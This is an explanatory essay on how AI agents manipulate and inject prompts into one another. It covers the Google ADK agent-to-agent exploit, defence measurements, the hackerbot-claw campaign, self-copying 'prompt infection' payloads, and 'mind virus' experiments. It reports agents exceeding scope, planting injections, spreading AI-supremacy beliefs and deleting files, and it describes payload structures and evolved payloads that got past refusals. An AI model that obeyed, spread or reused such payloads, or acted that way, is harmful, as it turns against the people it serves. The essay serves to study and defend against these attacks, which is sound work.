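# Adversarial manipulation between competing AI agents and what it means for oversight

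## How one AI agent can act on another

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, files and messages, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. An agent asked to buy forty office chairs will search for suppliers, open their catalogues, write to them, compare the replies and place an order, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Some companies already let language models set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters of generative AI pricing tools. As more agents come into use, more of what each one reads comes from other agents, which may serve people with opposing interests.

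Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to buy chairs, and two furniture sellers, A and B, each use one to quote prices and answer enquiries. The firm wants good chairs at a low price, and each seller wants the order at the highest price it can get. This is ordinary commerce, except that each seller has to persuade a language model, which takes in information in a peculiar way.

### One stream of text

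A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each step based on its training and its context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it for that step. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a controller program builds the context from the user's prompts, the interaction history, the model's tool calls and their results. The buyer's agent's context includes the standing instructions of the company that built the purchasing software, the firm's request, the agent's own notes, the catalogue pages that a web tool fetched, the files attached to each quotation, and the messages from the two sellers' agents. Much of this comes from people the agent does not work for.

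The software labels the parts of the model's input with tags for system instructions, user requests and tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence against low-authority text being treated as high-authority text. But the model receives the tags and the text between them as a single sequence of tokens, and it has to learn in training what the tags mean. It can go wrong by mistaking a web page for a user request, or by recognising the page correctly and obeying it anyway. Its outputs alone do not show which of these happened.

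Prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Many security engineers compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be reliably prevented. With a parameterised query, a program sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never treat the input as a command. A language model can't separate the two this way, because it only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older security problem in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for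 the outsider. A purchasing agent with the firm's payment card fits this description.

Current models turn every token into a vector and map instructions and data into the same vector space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between the two. The theorem does not cover systems that impose a boundary from outside, and it leaves open how often attacks on a well-trained model succeed. Ordinary computers also keep code and data in one memory, and engineers made them much safer by combining changes to hardware, runtime systems and programming languages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible fixes of a similar kind, including blocks of context that the model cannot execute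 and an external program that decides which content may authorise an action. It describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard boundary.

### Where a seller can reach the buyer's agent

Following the chair purchase from start to finish, seller A has at least these openings:

1. The catalogue page. Seller A writes it, and the buyer's web tool copies it into the context. It may contain an instruction that no human visitor would see, or simply a flattering description.
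2. The negotiation. Seller A's agent writes to the buyer's agent directly, and if one approach fails it can try another.
3. Attached files, such as a quotation or a specification sheet, which the buyer's agent has to open in order to do its job.
4. Sources that look independent, such as reviews, price-comparison feeds and market commentary. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, model a firm that can edit the market information reaching a rival's pricing agent, perhaps through an intermediary that formats the data. The edits contain no instructions at all: a price appears as "147 cents" where it used to read "1.47", or a gloomy sentence about demand comes with the figures. They tested this in simulation and do not show that any firm does it.
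5. Helper agents. If the buyer's agent sends a second agent to read the catalogues and report back, seller A's text returns in the words of a colleague.
6. The agent's own notes. Some agents keep a persistent instruction file, which the agent can edit and which the software loads into its instructions at each new session. A sentence that seller A gets into that file will be there for the next purchase too, when seller A may have no part in the conversation.

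Sellers A and B can also hurt the buyer without putting anything irregular in its context. Each can keep its quoted price high for as long as the other does.

### Principals, persuasion and manipulation

A principal is the person or organisation whose goals an agent should serve. The chair-buying firm is the principal of the buyer's agent, and each seller is the principal of its own. AI developers describe this relation in the documents that guide training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal for its Claude models, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. One of its examples of a party that is not a principal closely matches the chair case, as it involves another AI agent negotiating for a different person. Claude should be courteous to such an agent but need not follow its instructions, and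 should treat any instruction inside a document, a search result or a helper agent's output as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. Developers therefore try to train models to separate instructions from data, and a seller who plants instructions is relying on that training to fail.

Sellers are entitled to influence buyers. If seller A's agent truthfully points out that its chairs carry a longer guarantee, and the buyer's agent pays more for them, that is persuasion. For Claude's own conduct, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate influence from manipulation by the means used. Evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate appeals to self-interest are legitimate, while manipulation uses means that bypass a person's rational agency. Whether a language model has any rational agency to bypass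 is a hard question, but when an agent acts on someone's behalf, an easier test is whether that person or firm, its principal, would accept the means used. Manipulation is then getting another agent to act against its principal's goals by means the principal would reject if shown them. The firm would reject both the hidden instruction in the catalogue and a forged review, so both fail the test.

Some cases are harder to classify. Seller A's agent might say that two other customers are looking at the same chairs. That may be true, and an experienced human buyer would discount it as sales talk. A firm might accept the tactic but still be dismayed that its agent paid a fifth more because of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that developers mostly test agents on following users' requests, so the agents have had little exposure to senders who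 want to exploit them. This may leave them vulnerable to such tactics, and attackers seem to be taking advantage. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on plausible stories and false authority. Filtering out malicious text then requires detecting lies, which is much harder. The definition of manipulation therefore depends on what the principal would accept, and a message can meet it without containing a command.

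### Whose agents they are

Agents with the same owner work toward the same goal, as when the buyer's agent and its helper both try to get the chairs. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and results, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals. The main danger between agents with the same owner is that a mistake or planted text passes from one to the next because neither has a reason to distrust the other.

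Rival owners have diverging interests, so an agent that manipulates another may be doing exactly what its principal wants. Making every agent faithful to its own principal would therefore not remove the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about conflict in general in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

An outsider can also use one agent to reach another. For example, a fraudster with no chairs to sell could post a product review containing a planted instruction. Seller A's agent quotes the review in good faith, and the buyer's agent follows the instruction. Neither owner wants this, and the message comes from a counterpart that has behaved properly until then. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this kind of actor when it defines prompt injection as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

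Experiments cover these situations unevenly. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers still tested AI systems in isolation. Researchers have since run many agents together, but usually as copies of one model, with the researchers writing the goals of every side. Rival owners are represented in these studies only by instructions in the prompts, which are sometimes the same for each agent. The two sellers in the main experiment by Fish and colleagues ran on the same version of GPT-4, and the three agents that Anthropic set to work on incompatible tasks were all instances of one Claude model.

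Copies of one AI model behave more alike than people do. In one of Anthropic's software projects, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Two copies of one model might therefore coordinate prices or fool each other more easily than two products from different companies. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which put pricing agents from four providers in one market, finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion.

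### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report by Hammond and colleagues also supplied the vocabulary that much of the later work uses. It sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, as when the buyer's agent and its helper each order forty chairs. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, such as a sale that collapses although some price would have suited both sides. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in secret and at a third party's expense, as when sellers A and B both hold their prices up. Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not, but Hammond and colleagues doubt that this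 distinction will survive among agents whose communication can look very different from ours. A year later, *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models, used the same three categories.

This division by incentives describes how a group of agents can fail but covers rather little of what one agent can do to another, so manipulation fits it awkwardly. If seller A tricks the buyer's agent into paying a fifth more, money moves from the buyer to the seller, and no alternative would have helped one without hurting the other. This is not conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, nor is it collusion, since nobody cooperated. Their report covers such cases in a separate list of seven risk factors, with deception under information asymmetries and attacks on agents under multi-agent security.

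### A price game for two sellers

To measure any of this, researchers need a market in which they know what honest competition would look like. Several studies use the repeated game of price competition (a Bertrand game) that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used in 2020 to study simpler learning programs. In each round, sellers A and B each set a price, customers respond, and both sellers see the prices.

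In Fish and colleagues' version, a run lasts 300 rounds. Each agent sees its own cost, a ceiling on sensible prices, up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and the plans it wrote for itself in the previous round. It is told to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand works or that its competitor is a machine. The agents can send each other only prices. There is also no chair-buying firm to manipulate, because a formula stands in for all customers.

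With two sellers, the share of customers who buy from seller A is

q_A = e^((a − p_A)/μ) / (1 + e^((a − p_A)/μ) + e^((a − p_B)/μ)),

where p_A and p_B are the prices, a is the quality of the product and μ measures differentiation, that is, how far customers see the two products as different. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. A seller's profit is its price minus its cost, times its share. The standard market sets quality at 2, cost at 1 and μ at 0.25.

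Lee and Park use the formula to calculate two benchmarks. In the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, each seller picks its best price given the other's, and both charge 1.473 and earn about 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 for each and earn about 0.337 on each. Both sellers earn more at the monopoly price, but it is hard to sustain because a seller can earn even more by undercutting its rival. Under the formula, a seller that cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.925 earns about 0.41, and its rival earns 0.195.

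The profit index places any result between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive),

where π is the sellers' average profit, usually over the last 50 rounds. An average profit of 0.28 gives (0.28 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.5. The demand formula gives the values for other prices.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each | Customers who buy nothing | Δ |
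|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 (cost) | 0 | 1% | −1.95 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 6% | 0 |
| 1.622 | 0.280 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 27% | 1 |
| 2.350 | 0.223 | 67% | 0 |

Sellers earn half of the extra profit after only a third of the price rise, so a modest increase can already mean a high Δ. A price war can also push Δ well below zero. The last row shows that a Δ of 0 does not guarantee competitive prices, because sellers who overshoot the monopoly price can lose enough customers to bring their profit back down to the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* therefore reports a price index as well.

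Averaging can also hide one seller exploiting another, which matters more for the study of manipulation. When one seller charges 1.65 and its rival stays at 1.925, as in the earlier example, their average profit is 0.303, which gives a Δ of 0.7. If the first seller had tricked its rival's agent into keeping its price high, that Δ would still look like fairly successful collusion. Lee and Park caution that Δ summarises outcomes and does not establish intent to collude. Telling exploitation from collusion requires each seller's own prices and profits, and preferably a record of what each agent had read.

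## Prompt injection passed from agent to agent

An instruction hidden in seller A's catalogue can reach the buyer's agent through a helper's report, even if the buyer's agent never opens the catalogue. The attack works only if the planted text changes what the helper writes and the buyer's agent then acts on the report. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that injections with self-copying payloads can reach shielded agents this way.

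### A public agent and a maintainers' agent

The best-documented case comes from the GitHub repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, which other companies use to build agents. Anyone can propose a change to the code (a pull request), and the project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two AI agents that Google ran in the repository. A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could do little more than label them and post comments. A maintainers' agent took commands only from trusted accounts, in comments that began with its name.

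Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, found this path between them:

1. An outsider opens a pull request. Its description looks ordinary but ends with a note on how to process it.
2. The triage agent reads the description, as its job requires. The note asks it to post a comment that starts with the name of the maintainers' agent and continues with a request of the outsider's choosing.
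3. The triage agent posts the comment. Google had given this agent an ordinary user account with the status of a collaborator, so the comment appears under a trusted name.
4. A dispatching program checks who wrote the comment, finds a collaborator, and starts the maintainers' agent with the comment as its prompt.
5. The maintainers' agent carries out the request with its own, wider permissions.

He tested this in a replica of Google's set-up. At first the triage agent ignored his note, because its instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He rewrote the note so that the comment looked like a step those guidelines required, and the agent posted it. The maintainers' agent then listed its tools for him, including a command line it was not supposed to have but that nobody had restricted in the settings. An attacker could have used that command line to steal the agent's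 access token.

That token could not merge code, but it could edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and post reviews approving changes. In a second demonstration, Lisichkin turned a request for review into what looked like a record of a favorable review. A maintainer who trusted the record might have merged a malicious change.

Within days Lisichkin found the same weakness in a newer pair of agents in the repository. One analysed issues submitted by the public and could post the command that started the other, which wrote fixes. The fixing agent ran alongside a long-lived account token and a key to Google's cloud service. He could not tell from outside how much access either would have given.

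Google accepted both reports, hardened the repository and removed the newer agents' workflows, but it rated the danger lower than Lisichkin did. A person still had to merge any malicious pull request, and code passed through another internal review before it reached Google's codebase. The weakness was in a production system, but the exploitation was a researcher's demonstration. Pillar presents the case as the first practical agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. Other people had tried to inject prompts into the triage agent, and one got it to print a marker, but Lisichkin doesn't report anyone else getting from one agent to the other.

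### Why a filter at the edge misses the second step

Companies commonly screen input from outside. A filter at the edge of Google's system could have caught this attack only when the pull request arrived, and the note was written to look like routine procedure. After that, no more input came from outside. Google's own agent wrote the comment that started the maintainers' agent, in the format that the dispatching program expected. The program checked the comment's author and correctly found that the account belonged to a collaborator, but it could not detect that a stranger had chosen the words.

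A helper that summarises a poisoned page may hide the attack further by dropping the suspicious phrasing and keeping the request. The second agent then receives an ordinary-looking sentence in the helper's usual style. In its August 2026 guide to securing agents built with the kit, Google makes the general point that traditional perimeter security does not detect how an agent behaves internally.

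Shared protocols create more places where an injected prompt can pass from one agent to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Many companies run both. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, and it describes three ways to exploit that assumption. An attacker who gets in through a tool connection can have a request delegated to a more privileged agent. An attacker posing as an agent can add capabilities on the tool side. Text that enters through one protocol can also change what an agent does through the other.

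The idea reached a wider audience in October through a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. It describes a demonstration by the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin, in which a harmful instruction travels through chains of agents while every component formally does its normal job. The receiving agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than it would check outside input. The report also describes two flaws in MCP software, a serious one in a Google toolbox, since repaired, and a minor one in a product from the security company Rapid7. Both are conventional software errors that could give an attacker more reach. The report names no victims, so this is also a demonstration. It still points to a real gap in the rules, because the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements,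 according to Syed (2026) in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an internet draft by the same researcher.

### Fourteen routes through one system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried to measure how often such attacks work and what stops them. They built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides up the work and collects the results, and the other agents retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse data, check regulatory compliance and write the output. The attacker controls some of the text the agents read but none of the agents. An attack succeeds when an agent does something outside its permitted scope.

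They tested 14 routes, with 50 payloads for each, and sorted them into four categories:

- Direct injection through the user's input (three routes). The text tries to override the orchestrator's instructions, imitate system formatting or redefine the task halfway through.
- Indirect injection through tool outputs (four routes). The instruction sits in a retrieved document, a reply from an outside service, an extra data field or the description of a tool. Poisoned documents worked best of all 14 routes, at 48%.
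- Injection through messages between agents (four routes). A compromised agent puts instructions in its answer, copies the look of system messages, writes at such length that the receiver's own instructions drop out of its context, or asks for work from agents it should not be using.
- Cascading injection through the orchestrator (three routes). The orchestrator sends work to the wrong agent, combines poisoned results with good ones, or keeps a compromised job running.

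When the agents' only defence was written warnings in their instructions, 31.2% of attacks succeeded overall, and four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, separately and together.

| Success rate of attacks | Warnings only | Signed messages | Sanitising | Permissions by role | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
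| User's input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Cascading | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

In this system, prompt injections worked less often when they arrived in a message from another agent than when they arrived in a tool output. Passing an injection between agents seems dangerous mainly because of what the second agent can do, and less because agents are especially quick to trust each other.

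Message signing with provenance adds a cryptographic signature to every message, along with a record of which agent produced it, for what task, and which agents contributed before. The receiver sets unsigned messages aside. This cut injection between agents by 91%, and Paul and Nandy say this is because an attacker cannot forge a signature by injecting text. But a compromised agent can sign its own poisoned answer, and they do not explain how signing would stop that. In Google's repository, the triage agent's comment would have carried a valid signature. The provenance record seems more useful there because it could have shown that the request started in a stranger's pull request, but some program would still have had to refuse to act on it.

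**Sanitising at agent boundaries.** A program checks each message entering or leaving an agent against the expected format, limits its length, and runs a small classifier that looks for instructions where there should be data. Injection through tool outputs fell by 78%, but injection between agents did not fall, although the sanitiser inspects those messages too. The paper gives no reason. Agents legitimately send each other instructions all the time, so the classifier may have trouble telling injected instructions from legitimate ones.

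**Permissions by role.** The agent that retrieves documents cannot run code, and the agent that runs code cannot open the compliance database. Infrastructure outside the models enforces these limits, so injected text cannot change them. In the tests, the limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Many injections still succeeded, presumably because an agent can do damage with the tools its role allows, such as by corrupting a result.

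**Anomaly detection** uses a separate monitoring agent to compare traffic with a map of which agents normally message which others, and to flag unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences. It caught 84% of cascading attempts but did little against poisoned tool outputs, which can leave the pattern of messages unchanged. It might have worked well at Google, where a triage agent giving orders to the maintainers' agent would have stood out.

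Paul and Nandy report that all four together cut overall success to 4.2%. Their category figures, weighted by number of routes, average about 3.2%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. Either way the reduction is large, and the four added only 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

It is much less certain how far these results apply to other systems. The paper tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and gives the highest rate among them for each route. With 50 attempts per route, the 48% for poisoned documents has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers revised their payloads to get past the written warnings but then kept them fixed, whereas a real attacker would also adapt to the defences. They cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot, which found that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against leading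 defences.

A further limit applies to agents with rival owners. One company ran all six agents, so it could issue the signing keys, assign the roles and map the normal traffic. The chair buyer and its two suppliers have no common authority to do this. A valid signature from seller A's agent would show the buyer only that the message came from seller A.

### Security at the expense of cooperation

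An agent that distrusts other agents may also be worse at working with them. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents. After the agents had started a normal research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager or the robot's operator, so other agents usually had to pass it on before it could cause harm.

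The researchers tried adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts and giving the agents "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused or was wary, and an active version, in which it also warned the others. Without any defence, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs. This rose to 90% with active vaccines, 83.3% with passive vaccines, and between 87% and 88% with the two versions of the instructions. Results differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion only half the time without a defence, and passive vaccines did not improve this, but active ones raised it to 86.1%.

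To measure how the defences affected cooperation, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests in 5,400 trials and counted how often they complied. The defences tended to make agents less willing to comply, and for some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative. Peigné and colleagues call this a potential trade-off. The finding concerns OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a good colleague should sometimes question an odd request. The trials did not test whether the defences made the agents' research worse.

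Paul and Nandy's later study bears on the same question, although it does not repeat the experiment. They measured delay and false alarms but not how well the agents did their work. Their sanitiser wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If those errors are independent, about three in ten ordinary jobs with 15 messages would have at least one harmless message flagged. That share would grow with longer jobs, and somebody has to decide what happens to the flagged messages. But the other defences suggest that the trade-off is not fixed, since restricting which tools an agent can use does not make it more suspicious.

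### Attacks in use

In early 2026, an automated attacker tried to turn other people's agents against them outside the laboratory. From 21 February to 2 March, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for badly configured automation and attacked what it found. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an open source security advisory, also describes the campaign as autonomous and rates it as active exploitation.

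One target was an AI code reviewer in a project called ambient-code. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reconstructs the attempt from the project's logs. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's instruction file for AI agents, which the reviewer loads as trusted context. The new instructions were to alter another file, save the change to the repository and post a false approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the text as an attack and warned the maintainers instead. A second attempt, with the instructions disguised as review guidelines, also failed. Even if the reviewer had obeyed, it could not have changed the code, because its tool list allowed it only to read pull requests, list issues and comment.

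The monitoring company Datadog was another target. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the attacker opened two issues containing instructions for the agent that assigns incoming issues to teams, but both attempts failed. The text referred to some of the defences in that agent's prompt, so the attacker had evidently studied them.

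The same attacker did much better with ordinary software flaws. At Datadog, it hid a command in a file name, which a script then ran, although other protections limited the result to a harmless change on a side branch. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, it stole an access token through a misconfigured workflow, and the token was enough to take over the repository and delete years of releases. Pillar Security reports that the campaign also used a written prompt to direct developers' own AI assistants, so its use of prompts was not limited to the attempts that the two guarded agents refused.

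Injection also played a part in a successful real-world attack. Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, reports that in February 2026 attackers put an instruction in the title of an issue for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's triage agent read it, and the attackers stole the token for publishing new versions of the software. They released a version that installed another AI agent on users' machines. That agent was not malicious, and the release was removed within eight hours, but the attackers could have used the same access to deliver something worse. Nothing suggests that the attackers were themselves AI agents.

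Prompt injection attempts seem fairly common. Microsoft (2026) began studying AI agents in software workflows after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. It found a flaw in a Claude-based tool that could have exposed credentials, and the flaw has since been repaired. AI agents have also planted injections without their operators' approval. In a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic、OpenAI安全测试翻车* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's findings, the things agents planted during the tests included text that other AI coding tools might obey.

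### How often current models obey planted text

Developers' own tests show rapid improvement. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures from early 2026, when an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against the small model Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% within ten attempts. By June, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's new generation of models, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the company's system card. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

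Some of these percentages are per attempt and others are per series of attempts, so they are easy to misread. If attempts were independent, a 21.7% chance over 100 attempts would mean only about 0.24% per attempt. The larger number is more relevant to an attacker who can open as many issues as it likes.

In OpenAI's tests, how often injections succeeded depended heavily on where the text came from. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays figures OpenAI published in October, in which GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for an earlier model.

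Outside testers who look for harder cases still find attacks that work. In November 2026, the security vendor PromptArmor released *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its result is compatible with the developers' low averages, because a low average can include some successful attacks, and an attacker needs only those.

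All these tests measure whether a model obeys text from a source it should not obey. They cover the first step of an attack across agents, and better models should make that step rarer, but they may not cover the second step. The maintainers' agent in Google's repository received a command from a collaborator's account, and its designers had built it to follow such commands. If the command had requested something as routine as a code review, even a model with a perfect score on injection tests would have had little reason to refuse.

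## Messages that make agents pass them on

Lisichkin had to work out a route through one particular agent to reach the Google maintainers' agent. An attacker doesn't need to plan a route if the message gets every agent that reads it to copy it. The attacker plants the message once, and each agent that obeys passes it to the agents it deals with next.

In *Prompt Infection* (October 2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that an attack text could copy itself from agent to agent, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The text had four parts: an instruction to ignore the original instructions, a payload of tasks for agents according to their tools, a shared note in which successive agents collected data, and an instruction to reproduce the whole text. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the text, and its output passed along a chain of agents that summarised, edited and wrote. For comparison,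 the researchers tried a text that only instructed the first agent what to say to the second. When agents could see only part of the message history, this simpler attack rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying one continued along the chain.

When longer lines of agents shared a message history, however, the self-copying attack did slightly worse than the simpler one at stealing data, which required several agents to do different jobs in the right order. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of reproducing the text. Attacks also failed more often on GPT-3.5 than on the stronger GPT-4o, but mostly because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in carrying them out. When a self-copying attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5.

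They then let 10 to 50 agents talk in random pairs in a simulated town, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all fifty in the largest after about 10.7. The agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned, and the attack text manipulated that score. Without the manipulation, the infection soon died out, because agents had to recall the message to pass it on.

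Two years later OpenAI found messages of this kind that worked on its own models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes the simplest case, an email with a hidden request to reply only in Spanish and quote the entire email. The agent complied, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader. In another case, an attack in a dataset got a model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. Both attacks worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer one through Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had made copying an explicit goal of its automated attacker, so the finding does not show that such messages arise by themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and is training future models to resist such messages.

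### Two experiments with mind viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a slower kind of spread, in which one agent persuades another to adopt an idea. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. A mind virus may also change their behavior in other ways.

The first set-up was a software project with six agents, each running for 30 turns. Five were ordinary coding agents with a queue of tasks, a shared workspace and a memory file each. The sixth had a system prompt containing the payload and could only send messages. It could message all the others in one network topology, but in the second it could reach only one agent, which could reach the rest, so the payload had to survive at least two hops. The payloads were beliefs: a love of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country (China,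 America or Germany), and the supremacy of AI over humans.

At the end, each coding agent received a warning that its context was about to be wiped and a last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another language model then scored its memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale payload, a 3 meant that the agent argued for the cause in its own way or built something for it, while retelling a whale story scored 1. The test is strict, but it misses infected agents that don't write things down. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to resist the AI welfare payload mainly because it failed to use its memory file.

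The second set-up, the virus chain, was a simplified model of a large network. Two agents, each with its own computer, met and had ten turns each. The software then wiped their context, leaving only their files. One of these was a persistent instruction file, copied from OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, where it is called SOUL.md. The researchers wrote the payload into the first agent's instruction file and ran a fixed number of meetings between copies of that agent and clean ones. At the next hop, the newly infected agents were divided among the same number of meetings with a new batch of clean agents, and so on. Fixing the number kept the experiment affordable, because the meetings needed to follow a successful payload would otherwise have grown exponentially. The share of clean agents infected at each hop estimates how infectious the payload still is.

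When a payload asked for an action, a judge model checked whether the target's files reflected the payload and would probably make the target spread it in its next session. When a payload conveyed a belief, the researchers usually questioned the agent after the wipe. For example, they asked an agent with the AI welfare payload for advice on shutting down a fleet of old agents.

The researchers did not write the payloads by hand. They used an evolutionary search, which for the chain worked like this:

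1. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote nine candidates.
2. Each candidate ran through two hops and received points for attempts to spread it, for infection and, where it asked for an action, for the action.
3. The three best survived, with a penalty for resembling one another.
4. Kimi read the transcripts of their most successful runs and wrote three revisions of each.
5. The cycle repeated, usually for up to 14 generations, and the best candidates then had to survive five hops.

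The researchers used an open model to write the payloads because Claude models refused. Claude Code produced one of the final payloads by a different method, repeatedly revising a single candidate after preliminary messages had overcome its refusal.

### Which payloads spread, and in which models

Benign beliefs spread more readily than harmful ones. In the coding project, the whale and AI welfare payloads infected both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ones infected only Gemini. Infected Haiku agents set aside their tasks to write software for translating whale calls. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy payload wrote manifestos, added scripts that would run whenever the machine's command line started, and discussed how to "purge" colleagues who had not joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted its machine. Few payloads spread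 through the topology with two hops.

Biologists describe a trade-off between harm and transmission in parasites. In these agents, the obstacle to transmission was the host's safety training, which responds to what looks harmful. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four actions in the virus chain: creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly marking every file saved to a code repository, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini. The deletion payload worked on Haiku because the files were presented as rubbish left by a previous user. A payload for stealing secrets never spread on Haiku, despite several attempts to evolve one.

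Susceptibility varied widely between models and did not simply depend on capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers put a payload in its instruction file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, although less so when its instruction file was otherwise empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action payloads as the much smaller Haiku. The search had tuned the payloads to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may have had low rates partly because the payloads transferred badly. A search aimed directly at Sonnet also failed, so poor transfer does not explain its result.

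### How the content drifts

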